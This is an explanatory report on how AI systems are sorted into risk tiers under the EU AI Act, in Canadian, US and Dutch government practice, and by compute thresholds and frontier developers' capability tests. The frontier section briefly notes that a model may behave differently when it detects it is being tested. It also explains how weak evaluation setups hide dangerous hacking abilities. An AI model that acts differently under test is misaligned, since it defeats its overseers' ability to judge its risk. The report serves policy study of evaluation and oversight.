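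Some of the questions concern classification. In one, a contractor that supplies gas to a region adapts a licensed AI system and puts it into service under its own brand. A good answer must identify both the rules for high-risk systems and the rules that determine whether the contractor has become the provider. The test scores correctness separately from qualities such as speed and brevity, but the correctness score combines classification questions with questions about other parts of the Act, so the number of missed systems cannot be calculated from it.

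### Motive

People may also choose a low tier because it suits them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) warns of "risk hacking", in which a company chooses whichever risk calculation gives the most convenient answer. Suppose each recommendation made by reading software has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly denying a child help. The company could describe the risk as 0.1 per cent, even if the software makes 50,000 recommendations a year and so wrongly denies help to about 50 children. A company could also collect very little data, observe no harm and estimate the probability as zero.

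Gasiola and colleagues make a legal and conceptual argument and do not measure how often companies behave this way. If the Commission keeps its draft position that exempted systems need no separate assessment of danger, a company would gain more from describing its product's purpose carefully than from manipulating a probability. Companies could also have a motive to choose the high-risk tier, and in 2023 appliedAI expected those in doubt to do so to avoid legal trouble.

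The studies of people and language models can reveal errors caused by ambiguous law or missing facts, but not errors caused by wanting a lower tier. Hanif's participants and the appliedAI reviewers had no product to protect. Schnitzer's observed users were classifying their own projects and may have preferred a low tier, but there were no correct answers against which to check for that bias. The tests of language models supply a fixed description, so they cannot show what happens when a company leaves out an inconvenient fact. A model may classify a misleading description correctly and still put the real product in the wrong tier.

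Researchers could test whether self-interest affects classification by having providers and independent reviewers classify the same systems from the same full set of facts. If providers chose the lower tier much more often than reviewers did, self-interest would be a likely explanation. The test would work best if the providers' answers had consequences for them, because a company has little reason to understate a system's risk in an anonymous exercise.

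### Legal accuracy and later harm

All the accuracy figures in these studies measure agreement with a legal category. School researchers can compare a reading screen with how well the children later read, but nobody has compared the AI Act's tiers with the harm that systems later cause. A dangerous system could be correctly placed in a lower tier because its use is missing from the Act's list. The high-risk duties have not yet begun, so there is also little record of which tiers providers choose.

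In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) come closest to connecting tiers with harm. They collected news reports of AI incidents in several languages, grouped the reports that described the same event, and gave each incident a risk level. But they assigned these levels after the incidents, so the data cannot show whether anyone had put the systems in too low a tier beforehand. News reports also don't show how many similar systems caused no harm, so researchers cannot use them alone to calculate how often systems in each tier cause harm.

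The EU's database of exempted systems could eventually be a better starting point, because it will record a provider's claim of exemption before any harm occurs. Researchers could follow a sample of those systems and count the incidents, but they would have to find the incidents themselves because the high-risk reporting duty does not cover exempted systems.

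## How governments grade their own AI systems

Government agencies that use AI often choose the risk tier for their own systems, much as companies do under the EU's AI Act. Canada gives its departments a scored questionnaire, the United States gives its agencies a definition and a list of uses, and Dutch public bodies apply the EU categories themselves. Agencies have a reason to choose a lower tier even without profits to protect, because a higher tier takes staff time and can delay or stop a project. All three governments publish some of the results. No published audit appears to have re-graded a sample of systems in any of the three countries, so it is unknown how many systems are in too low a tier.

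### Canada's scored questionnaire

A Canadian federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it starts using software that makes or supports decisions about people. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. These questions cover the project, the algorithm, the data and the effects on people, including whether those effects can be reversed. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover how the department will reduce the risks, for example by consulting people or checking the data for bias.

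The risk points add up to a raw score. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, which takes 62 of the 77, it can deduct 15 per cent:

current score = raw score, if the mitigation score is below 62

current score = 0.85 × raw score, if the mitigation score is 62 or more.

The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I covers scores up to 25 per cent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75, and Level IV from 76 to 100. The table shows some of the duties at each level under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Secretariat has since renumbered parts of the directive, so some details may have changed.

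| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by outside experts | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Notice that a decision is automated | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Final decision by a human | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | None | Documentation only | Training courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
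| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

At every level, a Canadian department must also test for bias before launch, monitor the results and tell people how they can challenge a decision. Rating a system too low therefore removes less oversight in Canada than wrongly claiming an exemption does under the EU Act, where an exemption removes most of the special duties at once.

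### How one answer changes the level

Suppose a department builds software to decide applications for a disability benefit. Its raw score is 88 and its mitigation score is 61, one point below the threshold for the deduction.

| | Raw score | Mitigation score | Current score | Percentage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 88 | 61 | 88 | 52.1% | III |
| One more mitigation point | 88 | 62 | 74.8 | 44.3% | II |
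| One risk answer worth four points becomes "unknown" | 84 | 61 | 84 | 49.7% | II |

Under the original answers, a human must make the final decision on each application, and the head of the department must approve the software. Either change removes both requirements. The deduction affects more than a few borderline cases, because it moves any system with a raw score between 87 and 99 from Level III to Level II, and any system with a raw score between 129 and 149 from Level IV to Level III.

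The deduction is reasonable in that a department that has consulted widely and planned an appeals process has probably made its system safer, and the prospect of a lower level encourages others to do the same. But each department scores its own mitigation measures, and a lower level brings less scrutiny from the people who might notice that its safeguards don't work.

The third row of the table follows from the tool's instruction that departments must choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. Departments complete the first assessment at the start of the design phase, when they are likely to know least, so early scores will tend to be too low. A second assessment just before launch can correct this if the department has found the answers by then.

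Dutch government auditors use a more cautious default. *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, an article in an auditors' journal, explains that the auditors rate an algorithm's remaining risk as high whenever its controls are ineffective, and lower the rating only if the context or other safeguards justify it. If Canada gave unknown answers the highest score, more harmless systems would end up in high tiers, but departments would also have a reason to find the answers.

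### What a total score can hide

Because the questionnaire adds up points from different areas, a low score in one area can offset a high score in another. The 20 questions about a system's effects on people are worth 52 points, and the single question about the type of decision is worth 8. A system that scored the maximum on these 21 questions and zero on the rest would have 60 points, or 36 per cent, which would place it at Level II. The questions about data are worth 55 points, slightly more than those about effects.

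Such an extreme case is unlikely, because software with serious effects on people usually also processes personal data or uses a complicated algorithm. But the benefit software would need another 27 points from those other areas to reach Level III, even if its mistakes could do irreversible harm. One simple fix would be to place every system with severe and irreversible effects at Level III or above, whatever its total. Similarly, the EU always treats a system with a listed use as high-risk if it profiles people.

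The online form for the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* displays the current score and level, and departments can use it as often as they need. This helps an honest team see how a design change would reduce the risk, but a team that wants Level II can also find out which answers would produce that level.

The senior official responsible for a programme is also responsible for completing its assessment. Privacy officials review the assessment before publication, and the Secretariat oversees compliance across government. Review by outside experts is required only for systems at Level II or above, so an independent expert may never examine a system that a department has wrongly placed at Level I. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* says that the department chooses the experts.

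### What Canada publishes

Canada requires departments to publish the final assessment for every system, including Level I systems. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the answers for software that helps manage the employment insurance workload. The software scored 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points, which put it at Level I, with no expert review and no duty to notify claimants. A reader who knows how the programme works can go through the 20 pages and dispute particular answers.

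The World Privacy Forum, a research group, interviewed an immigration lawyer who reads published assessments to understand how software influences decisions about his clients. But there seems to be no official count of how many assessments fall at each level, and no audit of whether their answers are correct. Any count would have to account for changes the government has made to the scoring over the years, because the same system could have received a different level under an earlier version. According to a summary by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, people it consulted about the directive asked for a public register, stronger oversight and better assessments.

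### The American "high-impact" label

The United States uses a definition instead of a score to classify federal AI uses. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum calls an AI use "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health, safety or access to government services. It does not apply to national security systems.

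The memorandum lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who want to enter the country, deciding who is eligible for benefits, and hiring or firing federal staff. An agency can decide that a listed use is not high-impact as follows:

1. An official at the agency concludes that the use does not meet the definition and sends written reasons to the agency's chief AI officer.
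2. The chief AI officer records the decision and may overrule it at any time, but the official does not need approval in advance.
3. The chief AI officer gives the reasons to OMB if it asks for them.
4. The agency publishes a summary of the decision and its justification.

An agency must follow minimum practices for each high-impact use of AI. It must test the AI before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, and give people a way to appeal where appropriate. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the AI. The memorandum gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to comply.

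A chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a system if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still justified. Small, temporary pilots are also exempt if the officer certifies them, although they must follow the minimum practices where practicable. A system with a waiver keeps its high-impact label, so outsiders can still see that the agency considers the use risky. If the agency removes the label instead, the duties no longer apply, and it does not have to show that they would have been harmful or impractical.

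The memorandum also makes each agency's chief AI officer responsible for both promoting the adoption of AI and deciding how the agency identifies high-impact uses, and these two jobs can conflict.

### Uses without the label

Federal agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses, or 12.3 per cent. In 2024, under the Biden administration's rules, agencies identified 351 uses as affecting rights or safety, or 16.5 per cent of a smaller total. The share fell partly because NASA began reporting research projects and went from 18 reported uses to 425, only one of which was high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14 per cent.

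Agencies also reported 110 uses in presumed high-impact categories that they had decided were not high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) confirms that these are separate from the 445. If all 445 were also in presumed categories, agencies would have decided that about a fifth of the uses in those categories were not high-impact. If some of the 445 were not in those categories, the share would be higher.

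Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both years. Of those that agencies had identified as risky in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label in 2025 and 32 lost it. Another 8 uses, not identified as risky in 2024, gained one. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, such as software that helps FBI field offices triage threats. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

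These figures do not measure how many labels are wrong. The 2024 rules covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome. The 2025 test is narrower, so an agency could correctly remove the label from some uses even though the software is just as risky as before.

The phrase "principal basis" is hard to apply when software determines what a person will see. Suppose a program ranks 1,000 tips about possible threats and an agent has time to read only the top 100. The ranking is the only reason nobody acted on the other 900, but the agency might still say that the software is only an aid because the agent makes every decision to investigate. A teacher's nomination for a gifted programme works the same way, since it determines who reaches the test. OMB's memorandum warns that AI can create risk when it "silently declines to take an action" and says that a use can be high-impact even with human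 oversight.

Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, called the definition "extremely narrow" in an interview for FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told the same outlet that the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She suggested it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Canada's rules similarly cover software that supports a decision at any point, even if an official makes the final choice, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

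A broader test would also catch more harmless software, such as a program that converts an application form into searchable text. A broad scope can work in Canada because most duties depend on the system's level, and a minor tool at Level I has few of them. The American scheme has only one higher tier, so a broader definition would impose every minimum practice on every use it added. Some agencies may already apply the high-impact label broadly. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, and GovExec (2026) lists a voice assistant for its call centres among them. Labelling the assistant high-impact could be over-tiering, or it could be sensible if a veteran who can't get past it loses access to care.

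### Labels removed near the deadline

The high-impact label began to matter more as the April 2026 deadline approached, because agencies would have to stop using systems that did not comply. FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around that time, adding details and in some cases removing the label. When FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied, some said they had met the requirements, others had reclassified uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

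The timing suggests that the higher tier's added requirements influenced some of these decisions, but it is weak evidence of bad faith, because a deadline also prompts officials to recheck labels they may have applied hastily months before. NASA, for example, said it first identified three uses as potentially high-impact, then found after a thorough assessment that they did not meet the criteria. Only someone who examined the systems could tell how many of the removals were corrections.

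Labelling a use high-impact did not guarantee oversight either. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some required information about how the agency was managing the risks. Agencies first published most of these inventories before the deadline, so some may have completed the work later. FedScoop (2026) reported in July that the Department of Homeland Security had filled in most of its missing sections in an update months after the deadline. In that update, the department also retired some uses and said that others were at an earlier stage of deployment than it had previously reported.

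Some unlabelled uses leave no individual record. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report certain uses of ordinary commercial software together on a form, but requires them to list any high-impact use separately. If an agency does not recognise that its use of a commercial product is high-impact, that use can be left out of the detailed inventory. The same can happen under the EU Act when a company denies that its product is on the Act's high-risk list.

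GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, examined the AI inventories that 20 agencies had made for 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. Two agencies had listed software that they later decided was not AI. GAO did this audit before the high-impact label existed, and it checked the records rather than the risk of each system.

### What Dutch auditors found

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities used algorithms to help identify supposed fraudsters and wrongly accused thousands of people. The government later created a public register of algorithms.

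In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 public organisations to list the AI systems they were using or had tried in the past five years. Its report *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counts 433 systems, only 5 per cent of which were in the register. The full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), gives the number registered as 22. Many of the others did not need to be registered because they were experiments or had little effect on the public.

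Of the 287 systems that were in use or still being tested, 132 had a documented risk assessment. Another 81 had none, and the organisations did not know whether the other 74 had one. Organisations had made no risk assessment for a third of the systems they themselves considered high-risk. The assessments they had made ranged from full studies of human rights to short checklists, and most examined privacy.

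The organisations estimated which risk category each of the 287 systems would fall into under the EU Act. They rated 155 as minimal-risk, 60 as limited-risk and 30 as high-risk, and could not classify 42. The auditors warned that organisations had an incentive to choose a lower category to avoid the Act's strict requirements. Ewout Irrgang of the audit office told a Dutch broadcaster that "there is a drive not to classify AI systems as risky" (translated by DutchNews, 2024).

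The audit relied on what organisations reported without checking it, so it did not test whether this incentive had changed any ratings. Organisations have the strongest reason to under-rate systems they build themselves, because they bear most of the Act's duties for those systems. Yet they rated a larger share of their in-house systems as high-risk (17 of 115, or 15 per cent) than of their other systems (13 of 172, or 8 per cent). This comparison cannot rule out under-tiering, because the bought systems include ordinary office software and the two groups probably do different jobs.

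Some of the ratings are better evidence of confusion. Three organisations rated their fingerprint-comparison systems minimal-risk, limited-risk and high-risk respectively. All three could be right if they used the systems for different purposes, since the Act classifies by use. Another organisation had provisionally rated simple AI as minimal-risk and advanced image and text processing as limited-risk. This method is mistaken, because a simple program can be high-risk if it decides who gets a benefit, while an advanced one that summarises internal memos may not be. The organisation expected some of its ratings to change when it classified the systems properly.

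Organisations also complained about the burden. One said its developers spent so much time on accountability that the work could become paralysing. Many used a quick scan to decide which systems needed a full assessment, which saves time but adds a step at which a risky system can be missed.

### The Dutch government's response

Members of parliament asked the minister responsible for digital government how he would stop departments from rating their systems too low. He replied, in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), that each organisation is responsible for its own classifications. The government would help with guidance, a working group, advice sessions and webinars, and regulators would eventually supervise compliance with the Act. Guidance could prevent mistakes like rating a system by how advanced it is, but it does not change the incentive to choose a low category.

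Departments also promised to register their high-risk systems by the end of 2025. By September, the register contained 1,000 algorithms, up from 675 in January, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). The register also includes algorithms from local government and non-AI software, so the growth does not show how many of the 433 systems are now in it. The minister decided not to make registration a legal duty for now, but he asked the government's internal audit service to check whether the entries were accurate and complete.

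The promise covers only high-risk systems, so it also does not require an organisation to register a system that the organisation has rated too low. The public is therefore least likely to learn about the systems whose ratings most need checking.

### Who assigns the tier and who checks it

| | Canada | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the tier | The official responsible for the programme | Officials at the agency | The organisation, or the supplier if it bought the system |
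| Who can check it | The Treasury Board Secretariat, plus outside experts from Level II | The agency's chief AI officer, and OMB on request | Auditors now, and regulators under the EU Act later |
| What the public can see | The completed questionnaire for every system | An inventory, and reasons when an agency removes a presumed label | A register with no general legal duty to use it |

Canada gives the public the most reasoning, because even a Level I assessment includes the answers behind the score. The American scheme requires agencies to give reasons only for uses in a presumed category, so an agency that decides a use is not in any category does not have to explain why.

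The main argument for letting agencies grade their own systems is that they know them best. When reviewers in Germany tried to classify start-ups from public descriptions, they could not place 11 per cent of them, often because basic facts were missing. An agency knows what data its software uses and what its staff do with the results. Having to complete the assessment may also lead the agency to notice and fix a problem while the design can still change.

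Outside review would also be slow. If one reviewer needed a week per use, checking all 3,600 American uses would take about 80 people a full year. Useful software would sit idle in the meantime, which can also do harm. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) notes that after the Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for care budgets, staff did more work by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

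These are good reasons for the agency to supply the facts and propose a tier, but someone else could still make the final decision. In a year, two or three reviewers working at the same pace could examine all 110 American uses that lost a presumed label. They would miss uses that agencies had never recognised as belonging on the list. Finding those would require checking ordinary unlabelled uses. The 2022 Dutch audit shows that outsiders can do this kind of work in depth. Six of the nine algorithms it examined failed basic requirements, but the auditors did not choose those nine to represent the whole government, so the failure rate elsewhere could be much lower.

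## Compute thresholds and capability tests for frontier models

A government department can grade its benefits software by what the software is used for. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no single use, so lawmakers have sorted them by training compute, the number of calculations used to train them. Developers then test what a model can do and choose safeguards based on the results.

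Some very capable models now fall below the legal compute thresholds, and a weak test can miss a dangerous ability. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each put a model in a higher tier without proof that it belonged there. By late 2026 OpenAI was also applying this kind of caution to training, before it had a finished model.

### A screen that needs no test

Training compute is easy to estimate. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most such models,

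training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Doubling the number of tokens would raise this to 1.2 × 10²⁵. A developer can calculate this before training starts, so a regulator can learn the likely tier months before anyone could test the finished model.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", which the European Commission (2025) describes as a risk specific to the most advanced models that can significantly affect the EU market. The provider must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

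A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold must notify the Commission and can contest the presumption that the model belongs in the higher tier. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls the formal procedure for contesting it a key contribution of the Commission's guidelines. According to Freshfields, the provider must show that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider can exempt its own system from the high-risk list, but a model above the compute threshold stays in the higher tier unless the provider persuades the Commission.

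The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can consider the model's test results, its training data and how many people use it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later training as well as the original run. Developers of models above the threshold must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same number. California has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold, so a dangerous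 model trained with less compute stays outside the law unless the legislature changes the definition.

### Capable models below the lines

Compute was a better guide to ability when developers improved models mainly by making them larger. The table shows the formula's results for four open models, along with the developer-reported sizes used in the calculation and developer-reported scores on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

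| Model | Estimated training compute | Above the EU line? | Above California's line? | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | A little over 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No | 97.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (January 2025) | About 3.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No | 94.3% |

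The EU presumes only one of the four models to be among the most advanced, and it is the least capable of them at mathematics. Mathematics scores do not measure danger, but the Act uses compute as a stand-in for general ability, and ranking these models by compute put them in the wrong order.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made V3 with about an eleventh of Llama's compute by improving the model's design and training data. It then trained R1 to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at problems. This took little compute compared with the original training.

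The last model in the table is distilled, meaning that its developer trained it on the outputs of a larger, stronger model. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a model of the same size as the distilled one. That version solved 47 per cent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 72.6 per cent for the distilled model.

The Commission has partly anticipated this. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a distilled model's compute total includes the original model's compute, so a developer cannot avoid the rules merely by releasing a smaller version. But adding all of V3's training compute to that of the distilled model gives only about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the threshold.

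The gap has persisted with newer models. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, which uses 32 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens. That implies roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, not counting reinforcement learning, which could have brought the total closer to the EU threshold but is very unlikely to have brought it close to California's. Moonshot reported that the model fixed about 77 per cent of the software faults in a common coding test, compared with about 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest public model.

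Compute used to run a model also raises its ability, but neither law's threshold counts it. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an existing model on 1,000 worked examples, then made it keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. The original model solved 8 of 30 contest problems. The extra training raised this to 15, and the longer reasoning raised it to 17. The last gain required no further training, though it is small and comes from only 30 problems.

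The threshold can also put a model in too high a tier. As chips improve, more developers can afford to train a model with 10²⁵ operations. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level, many of which were no longer near the frontier.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds, but only as a first filter. They argue that regulators can use compute to choose which models to examine, because it is measurable early, hard to disguise and broadly related to ability, but that it should not determine the safeguards alone. Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, from the same year, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work well.

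The evidence since then supports Hooker on fixed thresholds, but there is still a case for using one as a first filter. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations is very likely worth testing, and testing it costs little compared with training it. The problem is the models that nobody tests because they fall below the threshold. A threshold of 10²⁴ would catch every model in the table, along with many ordinary ones. The EU's power to designate individual models can correct misses at less cost, provided the Commission or its scientific panel notices them.

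### When a model changes

A model's first tier assignment can go out of date because other companies often modify the model after its release. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. The suggested test, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's compute. If the company cannot estimate that figure and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP instead.

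This rule spares the thousands of companies that make small adjustments to a model for their own customers, but it is a very insensitive screen for new abilities. Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled their model's contest score with 26 minutes of training on 16 chips. That is tens of thousands of times less compute than a third of the original total. The fraction is indicative under the guidelines, so the Commission could still treat a low-compute modification as significant, but it would first have to find out about it.

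Developers have a reason to reassess their own models more often. Anthropic's policy from October 2024 called for a full assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one tested, or after six months of accumulated improvements to an existing model. Effective compute accounts for better training methods, so the trigger was less likely to miss a gain like DeepSeek's. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers a new round of tests in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, even though the company had tested the first Astra model only weeks earlier.

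### Which results trigger which safeguards

Capability tests are slower and more expensive than counting training operations, but they measure the danger more directly. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's own tiers depend on what a model can do, not on legal compute thresholds. The tiers cover a few areas where mistakes could kill many people or cause enormous economic damage.

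| Developer | What the tests find | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High capability, such as giving a novice meaningful help to make a known biological weapon | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Critical capability, such as attacking well-protected systems without human help | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
| Google DeepMind | An alert threshold, set below the dangerous level | A plan for further testing and safeguards |
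| Google DeepMind | A Critical Capability Level | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before release |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | A model not far enough below a capability threshold | ASL-3 safeguards |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes two levels, High and Critical. A High model can exist before the special safeguards are ready, as long as it stays in OpenAI's laboratory. A Critical model could do severe harm while it is still being built, so OpenAI requires protection during development even if it never plans to release the model.

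The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, published in September 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI that speeds up AI research. For the most advanced research abilities, it also calls for a review before large-scale use inside the company. An alert threshold, set below the dangerous level, gives the company time to prepare. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached this threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, and Google DeepMind started preparing safeguards without concluding that the model had reached the dangerous level.

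Anthropic's original policy matched each level of model ability to a set of protections called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 combines stronger defences against theft of the model with measures to stop people using it to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had also committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

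In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and loosened this link between levels and duties. The new version (Anthropic, 2026) moves the ASLs to an appendix and relies more on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses its models and safeguards together. It also provides for outside reviewers and separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans. Anthropic says it wanted to keep what had worked while making its decisions more transparent and accountable. A Risk Report can cover dangers that a single threshold would miss, but outsiders have more difficulty saying that a particular test result obliged the company to act.

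### Why a weak test understates ability

A model may fail at a dangerous task only because it lacked the right tools, instructions or time, whereas completing the task shows that it can do it. A poor test setup therefore mainly produces misses. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests models, lists an intention to avoid underestimating capabilities in this way among the features that developers' policies share.

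In 2024, Google's security researchers measured how much the setup of a test can change a model's score. Meta had published a test of whether language models could exploit software flaws, and the best score on one group of tasks, which involved buffer overflows, was only 0.05 out of 1. In a project called Naptime, the Google team gave models already on the market a debugger, a way to run code, more room to reason and several attempts. The best score rose to 1.00 on those tasks and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a harder group.

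If a company had set its cut score at 0.5, the first setup would have put these models in the lower tier and the second would have put the same models in the higher one. An attacker would use a debugger and try again after a failure, so the second setup was closer to a real attack.

Repeated attempts alone can make a large difference. If a model succeeds with probability s each time and the attempts are independent,

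chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − s)^k.

A 5 per cent success rate per attempt gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. This matters most when the attacker can recognise success and loses almost nothing by failing. In biology, by contrast, a person may not know that a step went wrong until weeks of work have failed.

A model's refusals can also hide its abilities. OpenAI based its published cybersecurity results for Astra, the first model it rated Critical, on a version with the access it gives vetted defenders, because the ordinary version would have refused some of the work. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

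Tests can also overstate a model's capability. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company built a replacement test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

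### Two decisions without proof

Even a good test may place a model near the threshold. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in 2025, Anthropic could release a model without the stronger safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the danger level. The company did not need to prove that a model was dangerous before adding those safeguards.

Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one trial, participants tried to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. It released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and concluded that the next level was unnecessary.

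Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards. Participants using that model scored 42 per cent in the trial. The groups were small and the margins of error on the two models' scores overlapped slightly, so the trial alone was weak evidence for putting them in different tiers. Anthropic also used other tests, but any cutoff can put two similar models in different tiers.

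In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as High in biology but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations about biology and acted against accounts that appeared to be misusing it.

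Both companies preferred to risk needless safeguards rather than a miss, much as the rule from medicine recommends when a miss would do far more harm. They could accept needless safeguards partly because most of them restricted a narrow set of biological topics, so someone using Claude Opus 4 to write software would seldom have encountered them.

Precaution also gives the developer more time to learn which tier is right. Without it, an unsure developer must either delay the release until the tests are conclusive or release the model unprotected. The drawback is that the question may never be settled, because once the safeguards are in place, the developer has less reason to spend money finding out whether they were necessary.

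### From release back to training

By December 2025, OpenAI was taking the precaution of planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.

The Critical level was harder to handle because safeguards had to be in place while testing was still under way. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level for Astra. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, paused internal work that did not meet the new rules, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

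The proof came 25 days later, in tests led by experts. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that the model was Critical and released it two days later with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened. If the company had waited for proof before tightening its controls, it would have spent those weeks developing a Critical model under rules meant for a less dangerous one.

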